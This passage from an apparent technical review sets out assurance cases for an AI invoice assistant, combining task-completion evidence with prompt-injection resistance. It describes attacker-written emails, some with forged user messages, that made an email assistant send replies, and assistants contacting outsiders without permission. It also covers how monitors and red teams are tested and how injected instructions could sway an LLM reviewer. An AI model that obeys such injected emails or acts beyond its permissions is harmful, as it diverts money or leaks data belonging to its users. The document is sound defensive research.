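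Suppose an agent observes exactly the same thing, o, in two states of the world. In one the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has faked the circumstances. If the agent acts with probability p when it observes o, it makes a mistake with probability p in the attacked state and 1 − p in the other. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. Fei and colleagues proved a limit for systems that see only text, and this is its extreme case, where the total variation distance is zero.

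The proof is sound, but it doesn't support the word "always". Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that such a pair of states exists in every deployment. They also say that a trusted way of checking a claim can remove the ambiguity. A recorded phone call to the supplier does this for a change of bank details. Under the theorem, the agent can still choose which mistake to make. The invoice assistant can refuse every unverified account, so that p is 0, and hand the genuine changes to staff. Those suppliers are paid late, but this costs much less than paying a thief.

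In their main experiment, an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to judge for itself how to treat the emails it read. Its user had asked only for summaries. An attacking model wrote emails to make the assistant send a reply, revising them up to 15 times in each of three separate streams. It succeeded in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 percent for the original emails. Many of the successful emails contained a forged message from the user. The best emails, unchanged, also worked 63.3 percent of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6 percent of the time on Gemini 3 Pro.

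The assistant's standing instructions favored the attacker. They told the assistant to send emails without asking whenever that seemed appropriate, and listed ordinary communication norms as one reason to do so. Clear limits reduced unauthorized contact in another experiment, which had no attacker but mixed authorized and unauthorized requests in one email thread. GPT-5.4 contacted an outsider without permission in 34 percent of cases, but in none once the user had stated that outside messages needed approval. For the older GPT-5.2, the rate fell from 65 to 12 percent.

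With the invoice assistant, the argument matters most for completion. Suppose an email reports that an order is in dispute and asks the firm to hold the payment. Holding it is right if the report is true but harmful if an attacker wrote it. The assistant can't tell these cases apart with any rule about account numbers, so it needs a trusted record of disputes or a person to call the supplier. Without either, more training cannot give it the right answer in both cases.

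### What a failed attack campaign supports

A failed attack campaign is evidence only that the agent resists attackers like those who tried. Nasr and colleagues note that a test can fail to prove a defense broken but cannot prove it robust. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly acknowledges that observing no failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

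How strongly a red team's failure supports the security claim depends on whether the team would have found a weakness if one existed. An assessor can check this by giving the same team a version of the assistant with a known flaw, such as a payment tool without its account check. If the team fails to steal money through that version, its failure against the real one is weak evidence of security. The assessor also needs a record of what the attackers knew, what feedback they received, how many attempts and hours they used, and when they decided to stop. A campaign of 15 attempts cannot support a claim about an attacker who sends 1,000 emails.

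With that record, a failed campaign can support a claim such as "Attackers who knew the design and had 100 attempts per morning caused a forbidden disclosure on fewer than 1 percent of mornings, with 95 percent confidence." If the attackers spent their time looking for a way around the monitor, their failure can also make it more believable that none exists. It cannot establish that no email can cause a forbidden disclosure, and the measured rate cannot be used to forecast losses, because nobody knows how many attackers there will be or how skilled they will be.

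The campaign must also cover both parts of the joint claim, task performance and security. Most of the tests described here reward attackers for making the agent do something, such as send a message or call a tool. A red team for the invoice assistant should earn the same reward for an email that causes a supplier to go unpaid.

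## Combining both kinds of evidence in one assurance case

An assessor of the invoice assistant may have a design proof about payments, a completion rate from simulated mornings and the record of a failed attack campaign. Each covers a different part of the joint claim and rests on its own assumptions. Safety engineers faced a similar problem when attackers began to threaten machines whose safety cases covered only accidents.

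### Safety and security in one argument

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, took an existing safety case and worked out which parts change when someone may be attacking the system. Their example is an outline case for a device such as a medical infusion pump. The top claim is that the deployed device delivers its service acceptably, now and in the future. The claims below it follow the supply chain backwards: staff know how to use the device, it is configured correctly, the device that arrived is equivalent to the one assessors evaluated, and the evaluated device has the required properties.

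Security changes most of this structure. The case needs a description of the attackers and their resources, a new claim about confidential information, and claims about malicious events as well as breakdowns. Attackers could also target the evidence by compromising a testing tool so that it leaves out findings. Bloomfield and colleagues also single out the claim that the delivered device matches the evaluated one. This claim is also a weak point for an AI agent whose model runs on another company's servers.

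They divide the claim "System is safe and secure" into issues that concern only safety, only security, or both. The same division works for the invoice assistant:

- Completion only: the model misreads an invoice with an unusual layout.
- Injection resistance only: the supplier list leaks on a morning when every payment is right.
- Both: a forged dispute notice holds back a payment, or a strict monitor blocks genuine suppliers.

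The main reason to write a single case is that some issues concern both properties. If two teams wrote separate cases, the completion team might leave out forged notices because they are attacks, and the security team might leave them out because no money was lost and no secrets leaked. Britain's National Protective Security Authority takes a similar view of machinery. Its *Security-informed safety* calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it does not consider security.

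An alternative, proposed in Johnson's doctoral thesis, is to keep the safety and security arguments separate but fix points at which the two teams exchange information. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, builds on that framework. The arrangement suits a railway, where different specialists and regulators handle safety and security. A single argument is simpler for an office assistant with one small development team, but the exchanges are still useful. For example, whoever tightens the monitor should tell whoever measures task completion.

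*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) combines arguments at different levels. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Arguments about the individual AI models support an argument about the safety of the whole system, which supports a top-level argument about the ethics of the deployment. Work at one level can reduce the work at another. For example, a monitor that limits sudden steering changes in a drone can loosen the requirements on the drone's AI model. The payment tool's account check does the same for the invoice assistant's model. The BIG argument does not merge safety with security, though Habli and colleagues call for closer integration of the two.

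One of their examples, like the joint claim, combines two requirements. A satellite that looks for wildfires must detect 95 percent of the active fires its instrument captures, and it must raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. A satellite that never raised an alarm would meet only the second requirement. Their ethics argument has a branch for each value and a separate branch for trade-offs. A case for an agent needs a similar trade-off branch, because a safeguard that protects one property can damage the other.

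This problem is worse for agents than for many machines. A train that detects a fault can stop, which is usually safe, but an invoice assistant that stops fails the task-performance half of its claim.

### Adding the two failure rates

With U for finished work and S for no forbidden effect, as in the joint claim, the simplest way to combine two test results is

Pr(not U or not S) ≤ Pr(not U) + Pr(not S)

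A morning when both go wrong counts twice on the right-hand side, so the sum may be too high but never too low. Huang proves the rule for any number of requirements and shows that the chances of a wrong bound add up in the same way. Neither the failures nor the tests need to be independent.

Suppose testers run the assistant on 1,000 simulated mornings that include an attacker's emails. A program checks the final payments and finds unfinished work on 30 of the mornings. Looking for forbidden effects takes longer, because specialists have to read the full records, so they examine 300 mornings drawn in the same way. They find no successful attack. The exact binomial method then gives:

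| Kind of failure | Test result | Upper bound | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished work | 30 in 1,000 | 4.26% | 97.5% |
| Forbidden effect | 0 in 300 | 1.22% | 97.5% |
| Either | Sum of the two | 5.48% | 95% |

Each bound has a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5 percent. Two bounds at 95 percent confidence would add up to a lower total of 5.0 percent, but with only 90 percent confidence in that total.

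Assuming that the two kinds of failure are independent would lower the combined limit by only 0.05 percentage points, to 5.43 percent. An assessor should not accept a doubtful assumption for so small a gain.

Checking both properties in every run tightens the bound further. If the specialists had examined all 1,000 mornings and found no forbidden effects, 30 mornings would have failed at least one requirement, giving a single bound of about 4.0 percent. The difference grows with the number of requirements. If 20 rules are tested separately, each with no violations in 300 runs, 95 percent confidence overall requires a bound at 99.75 percent confidence for each rule. Each bound is about 2 percent, and the 20 bounds add up to almost 40 percent. If the testers checked the same 300 runs against all 20 rules and found no violations, they could claim that fewer than 1 percent of runs break any rule.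 Adding bounds is therefore best kept for evidence that has to come from separate tests.

### When the sum is invalid

The rule works only if both probabilities describe the same deployment and the same distribution of mornings. Suppose the developer measures completion with the monitor switched off, then switches it on for the attacks. The assistant finishes its work on 97 percent of mornings in the completion test, and no attack succeeds in the security test. If the monitor blocks every payment, the deployed assistant will finish no work, yet the sum will still be 5.5 percent. Huang rules out adding a result for a deployment with a monitor to a result for one without it unless a separate argument connects them.

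Testers can sometimes apply results from an unmonitored agent to a monitored one. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes a shadow mode in which a monitor records what it would have decided but blocks nothing. If the monitor would have allowed every call in a run, switching it on should leave that run unchanged. Testers can therefore count every run with a would-be refusal as a failure and apply the resulting bound on the failure rate to the monitored deployment, as long as the monitor changes nothing else that the agent sees.

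Shadow mode cannot provide the security evidence, because it doesn't block any actions. *ZeroGate* recommends testing the actual setup by trying to reach the protected service directly with the agent's credentials, and by stopping the monitor to confirm that no other process can carry out the protected action. Replaying old records is also limited, because it shows what the monitor would have blocked but not what the agent would have done next. For example, when Huang applied a monitor's rule to recorded telecom runs, the rule rejected all 30 forbidden restorations of phone lines, but the agent's response to those rejections could not be observed.

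The evidence is also mismatched if the 1,000 completion mornings contained no attacks, because the 4.3 percent bound then does not cover payments that an attacker causes the assistant to miss. For example, a forged dispute notice could stop a payment on every attacked morning without causing a forbidden effect. To fix this, the red team can run each of its mornings with and without the attack, and count the attack as successful if the morning passes both tests without it but fails either test with it. Any failure on an attacked morning then either also occurs without the attack or has been counted as a successful attack, so the sum is valid again. Some ordinary random failures will be counted as successful attacks too, which makes the bound looser but still safe.

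Future attacks may also differ from the tested ones. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) studies injected instructions that stay close to the user's task, so the agent does much of what the user wanted but also commits one violation. For example, an email might ask the assistant to pay the right supplier for goods that never arrived. If every test attack demanded money for a stranger, the 1.2 percent figure is little evidence of how the assistant would handle that email. In Huang's scheme, results from an attack suite apply to the distribution that produced those attacks, and extending them to the attacks a deployment will face requires a further argument.

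Finally, the sum allows for failures that happen together, but it assumes that each bound is correct. If the same faulty program judges both tests, both bounds may be too low. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about AI in robots, likewise warns against pooling evidence without considering common causes of failure and differences in where each result applies. In the telecom study, a monitor that had learned from the benchmark's verdicts agreed with the benchmark on 161 failed runs, compared with the 93 expected by chance. Huang counts the two as one source of evidence because they share the same labels.

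### Replacing a test result with a design proof

A proof that every payment must match the order database contributes zero to the sum while its assumptions hold. If similar proofs covered every forbidden effect, the rule would become

Pr(not U or not S) ≤ Pr(not U) + Pr(an assumption fails)

Only the completion figure would then come from a test, so the whole 5 percent allowance for error could apply to it, and its bound would fall from 4.3 to about 4.0 percent. If the account check is out of service on at most 0.2 percent of mornings, the total is about 4.2 percent. Reaching a bound of 0.2 percent by testing alone would take 1,843 attacked mornings without a forbidden effect.

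The 0.2 percent has to be the rate at which something goes wrong per morning. An assessor may also suspect that the payment tool has a permanent flaw and put the chance at 1 percent. That 1 percent is a degree of belief, and adding it to the sum would be misleading because, if the flaw exists, an attacker who finds it can use it every morning. The assurance case is clearer if it lists the absence of such a flaw as an assumption and gives the supporting evidence.

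Each proof should replace only the part of the test result that it covers. Dongol's theorems cover leaks and the payment rule covers diverted payments, but neither covers both. If one of these proofs is missing, the figure for the harm it would have covered still has to come from the attack tests.

Design can also support part of the completion claim. The plan verifier in SOTERIA, by He and colleagues, also checks that a plan cannot get stuck. It confirms that each step is reachable and that, wherever the plan branches, at least one branch can always be taken. But a plan can pass this check and still halt safely without doing the task. The check therefore doesn't show that suppliers get paid, and most of the evidence for the completion figure must still come from tests.

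### A ledger of typed claims

Huang proposes an assurance ledger to stop writers from combining results that don't belong together. Each requirement has an entry that names the deployment, when the requirement applies and what would count as enough evidence. Each piece of evidence has a record of its own, with its source, its assumptions, the tests or distribution it covers, and the type of claim it supports:

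| Type of claim | Meaning | Example for the invoice assistant | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | True of every run, under stated assumptions | The payment tool refuses any account not on file. | Zero while the assumptions hold |
| Suite | No violation in a named set of tests | The assistant paid no order twice in 500 stored test cases. | None without an argument that the tests represent future work |
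| Risk bound | A limit on a probability, with a stated confidence and distribution | Work is unfinished on at most 4.3 percent of mornings. | The value of the bound, if it is an upper limit |
| Descriptive | A summary with no guarantee | The monitor flagged 12 percent of emails. | None |

The ledger then gives each requirement a status. It is *established* if suitable evidence meets the stated standard, *addressed but not established* if an available method could provide such evidence but has not yet done so, and *unaddressed* if no available method could. The records also distinguish a check that nobody has run from one that found nothing.

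In the telecom study, seven of the 20 rules were established on the test suite, and agents had broken each of the other 13 at least once. The rule against restoring a line after its contract had ended is listed twice, as unmet for the original deployment, where the agent broke it 30 times, and as established exactly for a deployment with a monitor. A stricter version, which depends on whether the contract had actually ended, was unaddressed because no method could check anything beyond the company's records. Similarly, for the invoice assistant, "the account on file" may not be "the supplier's account".

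"Established" can mean very little when the standard is low. Huang required only that a rule apply in at least one run and never be violated, although each of the seven rules applied in at least 83 runs. The rule to check data usage before selling more data held even in the run where the agent sold data to a customer who had plenty left. The ledger works well for keeping evidence within its scope, but someone still has to write requirements that are worth meeting.

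### Published cases and templates

No published assurance case for an AI agent appears to cover both task completion and injection resistance. The closest joint case is for a power grid. Netkachova, Bloomfield and colleagues (2015), in *Using Structured Assurance Case Approach to Analyse Security and Reliability*, argued that a network of 32 substations would keep supplying electricity while under cyberattack. Their argument has three main steps:

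1. They replaced the broad claim that the grid is reliable with a claim that it is reliable under specified attacks.
2. They replaced the real grid with a simulation and argued that the two were equivalent for this purpose.
3. They divided reliability into two measurable requirements. Each customer must have power at least 99 percent of the time, and lost power must not exceed 20 percent of the grid's nominal capacity.

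The simulated grid met both requirements in runs that each covered ten years of operation. The case included only one kind of attack, through a substation's firewall. Writing the argument for step 2 also exposed a fault in the simulation, which treated electricity use as constant when real demand rises and falls. The invoice assistant's simulated mornings need the same scrutiny, as does the way testers average the results. Netkachova and colleagues measured results for each customer separately because a good average could hide one who never had power. A good completion rate could likewise hide one supplier whose invoices the assistant never pays.

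The published cases for language models address other questions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) presents a full case in GSN, but it starts from the risk of deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developer's aims. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the security half, with one GSN case for models that write code and another for models that handle ordinary language. It arranges the safeguards in five layers: access to the system, input checks, the model, output checks, and later use of the output. A sixth layer manages the others as new attacks appear.

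Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues include counter-claims beside the goals in their diagrams, such as a warning that attackers may exploit unusual cases the safeguards do not cover. This is worth copying because it shows readers where the writer expects trouble. However, they leave out the argument for task completion, and they leave open whether blocking a legitimate request counts as a failure. For the invoice assistant, blocking a legitimate request must count as a failure.

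*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers a more general template, drawn from a review of 112 studies. Several of its claim types fit an agent. A *constrained* claim holds only within stated conditions, such as invoices from existing suppliers. A *tool-use limited* claim is that the system can run only approved tools. The template also separates limits that outside software enforces from limits that depend on the model's own behavior. The claim "the assistant cannot pay a stranger" gives much more assurance when the payment tool enforces it than when the model usually refuses.

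The review found that many existing cases lacked clear thresholds and a stated standard for evidence. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after release. The template therefore includes places for the writer to state the acceptable level of risk, the standard for evidence and the changes that require a new assessment. Its claim types are all about safety, so the writer has to add the claim that the agent does its job.

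### An example case for the invoice assistant

The following case describes a hypothetical assistant and uses the invented test results from the worked sum. An ordinary program lists the payable orders, a model without tools reads each email in a fresh session and picks an order from the list, and the payment tool checks every payment. The labels follow GSN. G, S and Sn mark goals, strategies and evidence, as before, and C, J and A mark context, justifications and assumptions. "Undeveloped" marks a goal that still needs support, which GSN diagrams show with a hollow diamond (*LLMs as Judges*, 2025).

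- G1: On at least 94 percent of mornings, deployment 1.0 finishes its work and causes no forbidden effect. (Risk bound, 95 percent confidence.)
    - C1: Deployment 1.0 is one fixed combination of model, prompt, program, tools and permissions at one firm.
    - C2: The work is finished when the queue holds one correct payment for each due invoice and the report matches the queue. Staff handle new suppliers and invoices of $20,000 or more, and handing these over counts as correct.
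    - C3: A forbidden effect is a payment that breaks the payment rules, or a disclosure to an outsider beyond the written list.
    - C4: Attackers know the design and can try 100 emails each morning. They cannot write to the order database or submit requests as staff.
    - S1: Limit forbidden payments, forbidden disclosures and unfinished work separately, then add the limits.
        - J1: The sum does not require the failures to be independent.
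        - G2: No email can cause a payment that breaks the payment rules. (Exact.)
            - G3: The payment tool refuses any payment that is not due, repeats an earlier one, or differs from the database in account or amount.
                - Sn1: A computer-checked proof of the tool's checking code.
                - Sn2: Test results, including two simultaneous requests to pay one order.
            - G4: The assistant has no other way to move money.
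                - Sn3: A review of its permissions and network access.
                - Sn4: Attempts to reach the bank with the assistant's own credentials, with the payment tool running and switched off.
            - G5: The tool refuses any account that changed without a recorded call to the supplier.
                - Sn5: Tests with altered accounts, and a list of every person and program that can edit the records.
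                - A1: Attackers cannot intercept the call or change the stored phone number.
        - G6: Forbidden disclosures occur on at most 1.2 percent of mornings. (Risk bound, 97.5 percent confidence.)
            - S2: Close most routes by design and test the rest.
                - G7: Data can leave only through payments and the report to staff.
                    - Sn6: A review of the program and its network access.
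                - G8: A skilled red team could not cause a forbidden disclosure.
                    - Sn7: Records of 300 attacked mornings with no success.
            - A2: Suppliers learn nothing important from the timing of payments.
        - G9: Work is unfinished on at most 4.3 percent of mornings. (Risk bound, 97.5 percent confidence.)
            - G10: The program cannot get stuck.
                - Sn8: The output of a program verifier.
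            - G11: The assistant usually finishes its work, even under attack.
                - Sn9: Results from 1,000 attacked mornings, with 30 failures.
            - G12: The outcome check notices every unpaid supplier. (Undeveloped.)
            - A3: Staff record returned goods and disputes before a payment falls due.
    - S3: Show that the test results apply to the assistant in use.
        - G13: Every test ran deployment 1.0 with the payment tool's checks switched on.
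            - Sn10: A record of the configuration for each run.
        - G14: The test mornings resemble the firm's real work.
            - Sn11: A comparison with the past year's invoices.
            - A4: The mix of work will stay similar.
        - G15: The model's provider serves the same version that the testers used. (Undeveloped.)
        - G16: Future attackers will do no better than the red team. (Undeveloped.)

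The three limits add up to 0 + 1.2 + 4.3 = 5.5 percent, just inside the 6 percent that G1 allows. At a firm with 250 working mornings a year, 6 percent means up to 15 mornings with a fault. Whether that is acceptable depends on the faults. A late payment that staff notice the same day does little harm, so a buyer might accept 15 of those but not a single leak of the supplier list. That buyer should ask for a separate, much lower limit on disclosures.

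G2 follows the principle that the component that proposes an action must not also certify the fact that authorizes it. The principle comes from *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026), a study of agents that read images and screens. In that study's design, a text-reading program might certify with 93 percent confidence that a document contains the words "Pay Vendor A", but this doesn't establish that anyone should pay. In the invoice case, the model proposes an order and the database supplies the account and the amount.

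The case does not yet support G1, because three of its goals are undeveloped. G12 could change the total, because the 4.3 percent is too low if the outcome check misses failures. If the check misses more than about 11 percent of failures, the total exceeds 6 percent and the case cannot support G1, even with the same test results. Staff could estimate how many failures the check misses by examining a random sample of the mornings it passed.

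The firm could support G15 by running the model on its own computers, or by having the provider promise in a contract not to change the version. The promise would be weaker support because the firm would still have to trust the provider.

No test can settle G16, so the writer has to make it an assumption and name the red team's methods in G1. If attackers improve, disclosures and missed payments may both exceed their limits. G2 does not depend on G16, because the payment tool checks the account, so better-written emails would still not divert a payment. Without that check, G2 would also rely on the red team, and the limit on stolen payments would hold only until attackers improved.

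## Reviewing the argument and looking for its weak points

The example case marks three goals as undeveloped, so any reader can see that they need more support. A reviewer also has to find the weaknesses that the writer missed.

*LLMs as Judges* describes a four-stage review that Kelly proposed in 2007 and the GSN standard later adopted. The stages run from easiest to hardest:

1. The reviewer traces each claim to the evidence beneath it.
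2. The reviewer looks for structural errors, such as circular arguments and claims with no support.
3. The reviewer checks that the wording is complete and unambiguous. The example case would fail here, because it refers to a written list of permitted disclosures without including it.
4. The reviewer asks whether the evidence, even if it is all correct, is enough to support the conclusion.

Kelly warned that reviewers who have to dig the argument out of a long document, a task he called "industrial archaeology", may comment mainly on the presentation and never reach stage 4.

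### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. *Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, illustrates the three kinds with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A *rebutting* defeater is a counterexample to the claim (Tweety is a penguin). An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence (Tweety is a bat). An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the inference (Tweety belongs to a species that flies, but is too young to do so).

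A reviewer of the invoice assistant's case might raise these:

| Kind | Target | Defeater | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim that the assistant has no other way to move money (G4) | Its login to the accounting software also lets it issue refunds. | A full list of what the login permits, with refunds switched off |
| Undermining | The computer-checked proof of the payment tool's code (Sn1) | The proof covers an earlier version of the code. | A matching digital fingerprint for the proved code and the running code |
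| Undercutting | The step from a correct check (G3) to a correct payment (G2) | The tool tells the bank software only which supplier to pay, and that software looks up the account again on the payment date. | A code review showing that the bank receives the exact account number that the tool checked |

The undermining defeater reveals a gap in the example. Goal G13 requires every test to have used deployment 1.0, but it does not cover the proof, which is not a test. The undercutting defeater is the hardest to notice because all the evidence beneath G2 could be correct, yet the money would still go to the wrong place if someone changed the account after the check.

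### Building a case out of doubts

Goodenough and colleagues use defeaters to build the argument as well as to attack it. Their method, eliminative argumentation, goes back to Francis Bacon's idea that a claim gains support only as people remove reasons to doubt it. In this view, a successful test supports a claim only if it removes a particular doubt.

Their main example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguities and a set of logs that show no user errors. They list six doubts about this evidence:

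- The experts may have reviewed an old design.
- The review process may have been poor.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
- There may have been too few trials.
- The users may have been unusual.
- The conditions of use may have been unusual.

In the example, the developer has removed the first four of six doubts. Goodenough and colleagues write the confidence as 4|6, read as "four out of six". This is not a fraction, and it doesn't mean the claim is 67 percent likely to be true. They care more about the two remaining doubts, because these show the developer what to work on next.

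Someone can always think of another doubt, so the developer stops when no further doubt seems credible, and that judgment may be wrong. Counting the doubts removed can also mislead, because a single remaining doubt may be serious. A developer who has removed 19 of 20 doubts about the invoice assistant seems close to finished, but the last doubt might be that clerks change account numbers without phoning the supplier.

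### What Assurance 2.0 adds

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use defeaters in an approach called Assurance 2.0. It keeps the ordinary argument in favor of the claim and uses defeaters to challenge it. The goal is *indefeasible* confidence, which means that the assessor believes the claim and is also confident that no overlooked doubt would change that belief. Bloomfield and Rushby assess confidence from four perspectives:

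- *Logical soundness*: the conclusion of each step must follow from its premises. In the example case, the step to G2 needs an extra premise, that the bank pays the account the tool checked.
- *Probabilistic assessment*: the assessor estimates how strongly the evidence supports each claim.
- *Dialectical examination*: people try to defeat the argument, and the case records each defeater along with the answer to it. An answer can have defeaters of its own.
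- *Residual risks*: some doubts will remain, and someone has to accept them openly. The possibility that future attackers will do better than the red team is one.

Assessors can use probability to estimate how strongly the red team's 300 failed mornings support the claim that the assistant has no disclosure flaw. Suppose testers plant a disclosure flaw in each of ten copies of the assistant, and the red team finds nine of them. The team would then miss a real flaw of similar difficulty about 10 percent of the time. Since the team found no real flaw, an assessor who started with even odds that one existed should now be 91 percent sure that it doesn't. If the team had found only two of the planted flaws, the assessor should be only 56 percent sure.

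### Can a whole case have a confidence score?

Extending such calculations to the top claim, to give the whole case one number, is difficult because the doubts may overlap. Suppose the top claim needs 20 supporting claims, and the assessor is 95 percent sure of each. If the claims are either all true or all false, the assessor can be 95 percent sure of the top claim. If they are independent, that confidence falls to 36 percent, and if exactly one of them must be false, it falls to zero. An assurance case rarely contains evidence about which of these situations applies.

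Averaging the scores avoids the question but can give absurd results. If 19 of the 20 claims are certainly true and one is certainly false, the average is still 95 percent.

People who propose scoring methods usually present an example that gives a plausible answer. They seldom run controlled experiments or compare past scores with what later happened. Critics have found examples where these methods give implausible answers, and they argue that nobody should use such scores to approve a critical system until the methods are better validated. This is a good reason to leave an overall confidence score off the certificate. The criticism doesn't apply to the 4.3 percent bound on unfinished work, which comes from counting failures in a random sample.

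### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but the official inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case cost more than £400,000 and took nearly four years, according to passages from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The same passages describe a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

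*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists what went wrong with the Nimrod safety case. The original manufacturers wrote the case. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. The manufacturers left 40 percent of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. They did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel lines ran close to hot pipes. Officials signed off the case during a slide presentation.

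The person who signs the certificate could also ignore the undeveloped goals in the invoice case, and then marking them as gaps would do no good.

Haddon-Cave also warned about GSN, having seen diagrams that were yards long. He thought that starting from the goal of proving a system safe could lead people to shape the argument to fit the answer they wanted. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", keeping them short and writing them in-house with help from front-line staff. The accounts clerks could contribute a lot to the invoice assistant's case, since they know whether anyone really phones the supplier on a busy day. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

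### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised a more general objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She warned of confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and ignore the rest. In *NYTimes* (2014), a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, she argued that a required process avoids this bias because the developer doesn't choose which information to give the regulator.

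Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the offshore safety case systems in Britain and Australia, replied to Leveson's 2011 paper in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He agrees that confirmation bias is a problem but says this is why both countries rely on regulators to challenge each case rigorously. He adds that fixed rules have a similar weakness, since they amount to a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some common criticisms of safety cases, such as the belief that engineers write them only at the end of development, but they consider the concern about confirmation bias credible.

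A required process can force a developer to disclose bad test results, but like the early safety laws, it does little to anticipate new kinds of failure. Eliminative argumentation helps, but a biased developer can still choose doubts that are easy to answer. The most useful defeaters will probably come from reviewers who benefit from finding them.

### Do assurance cases improve outcomes?

There is little good evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson points out that she gave no source and says the published North Sea figures don't support her claim. He agrees with her that rigorous studies are scarce. The effect of safety cases is hard to measure because major accidents are rare and industries change in other ways while safety cases are being introduced. Ordinary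 workplace injuries are more common, but their rate does not track the risk of a major disaster.

The best evidence Wilkinson offers is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that British safety case rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. For some companies, writing the case was the first time they had examined their operations so systematically. Views on safety culture were mixed but more positive than negative, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review covered perceived benefits, so it is better evidence that companies found the exercise useful than that it prevented accidents.

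Agents would be easier to study than oil platforms because their failures are common and take little effort to simulate. Researchers could plant flaws in a set of agents, give some reviewers an assurance case and others only the raw test results, and count how many flaws each group found.

### How AI safety cases differ from engineering practice

Most published safety cases for advanced AI models leave out much of what safety engineers would expect, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The paper mainly criticizes them for concentrating on the decision to deploy a finished model. Engineers start a safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of design decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument that it is safe. A developer who tests a finished model and finds nothing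 wrong has likewise supplied only one part of the argument for the model's safety.

The paper also finds evidence attached to claims with no argument connecting them. One published example does this for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. The invoice case has a milder version of this problem, because the proof Sn1 sits directly beneath G3 with no explanation of why correct checking code ensures that the running tool refuses bad payments.

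*Clear, Compelling Arguments* recommends basing the case on a continuing risk assessment to avoid what Haddon-Cave called "paper safety". The developer lists possible hazards, removes those it can, reduces the others and records the remaining risk. A named person then decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. Under the British legal standard of "as low as reasonably practicable", a developer may stop reducing a risk when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

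For the invoice assistant, the developer could use this record to document why it gave the assistant no browser and who accepted the risk that suppliers learn something from payment timing. Covering the language model's whole life would be harder, because a small developer that rents a model knows little about how its provider trained it. The provider would have to supply part of the through-life evidence.

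The paper's own example case has separate arguments about controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, in line with the paper's advice. Its evidence comes from existing research on various systems, so the case illustrates a better structure but doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* is less convincing about risk cases, which argue that a system is dangerous. An earlier proposal for AI would have reviewers read a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. The paper objects that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Even if both points are true, reading a second, opposing case could still reduce reviewers' confirmation bias.

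### Language models as reviewers

Language models could make review cheaper. *LLMs as Judges* tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four published GSN cases, covering an infusion pump, a car's lane management system, part of Baidu's self-driving software and a messaging server. Each model reviewed every case against each of Kelly's four criteria, using three prompts: a plain one, one with step-by-step instructions, and one that added a worked example. Five runs of each combination produced 960 reviews.

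The models scored the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed), and their average scores ranged from 2.5 to 3.75. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between −0.16 and 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because it treats scores of 2 and 3 as no closer than 1 and 5, but one model's score was still a poor predictor of another's.

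One of the researchers then rated the reviews for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, again with 1 as the best score. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an average of 1.95 when its prompt included the worked example and 2.92 with the plain prompt. But its reviews were often better explained than they were useful. When it looked for defeaters with the worked example, it scored 1.1 for informativeness but a worse 3.0 for usefulness.

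The infusion pump case contained real errors, including five labels that each appeared on two goals. GPT-4.1 found all five in one review. Gemini reported that both goals labeled G3 lacked support, although one had it. All four models sometimes overlooked undeveloped goals, which should be among the easiest problems to find. The models also criticized cases for lacking information that was in separate documents the researchers had not given them.

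These models are now well behind the best available, so newer ones may do much better. The study also had no agreed set of correct reviews to compare with, and one person rated all 960.

Better models would still be exposed to injected instructions. The invoice assistant's security evidence includes the red team's emails, and a dishonest developer could hide an instruction to approve the case in hundreds of pages of test logs. It is safer to use the model to suggest defeaters for people to check, and to give its approval no weight, because a false approval could let a dangerous flaw through, while checking a false defeater wastes some of a reviewer's time.

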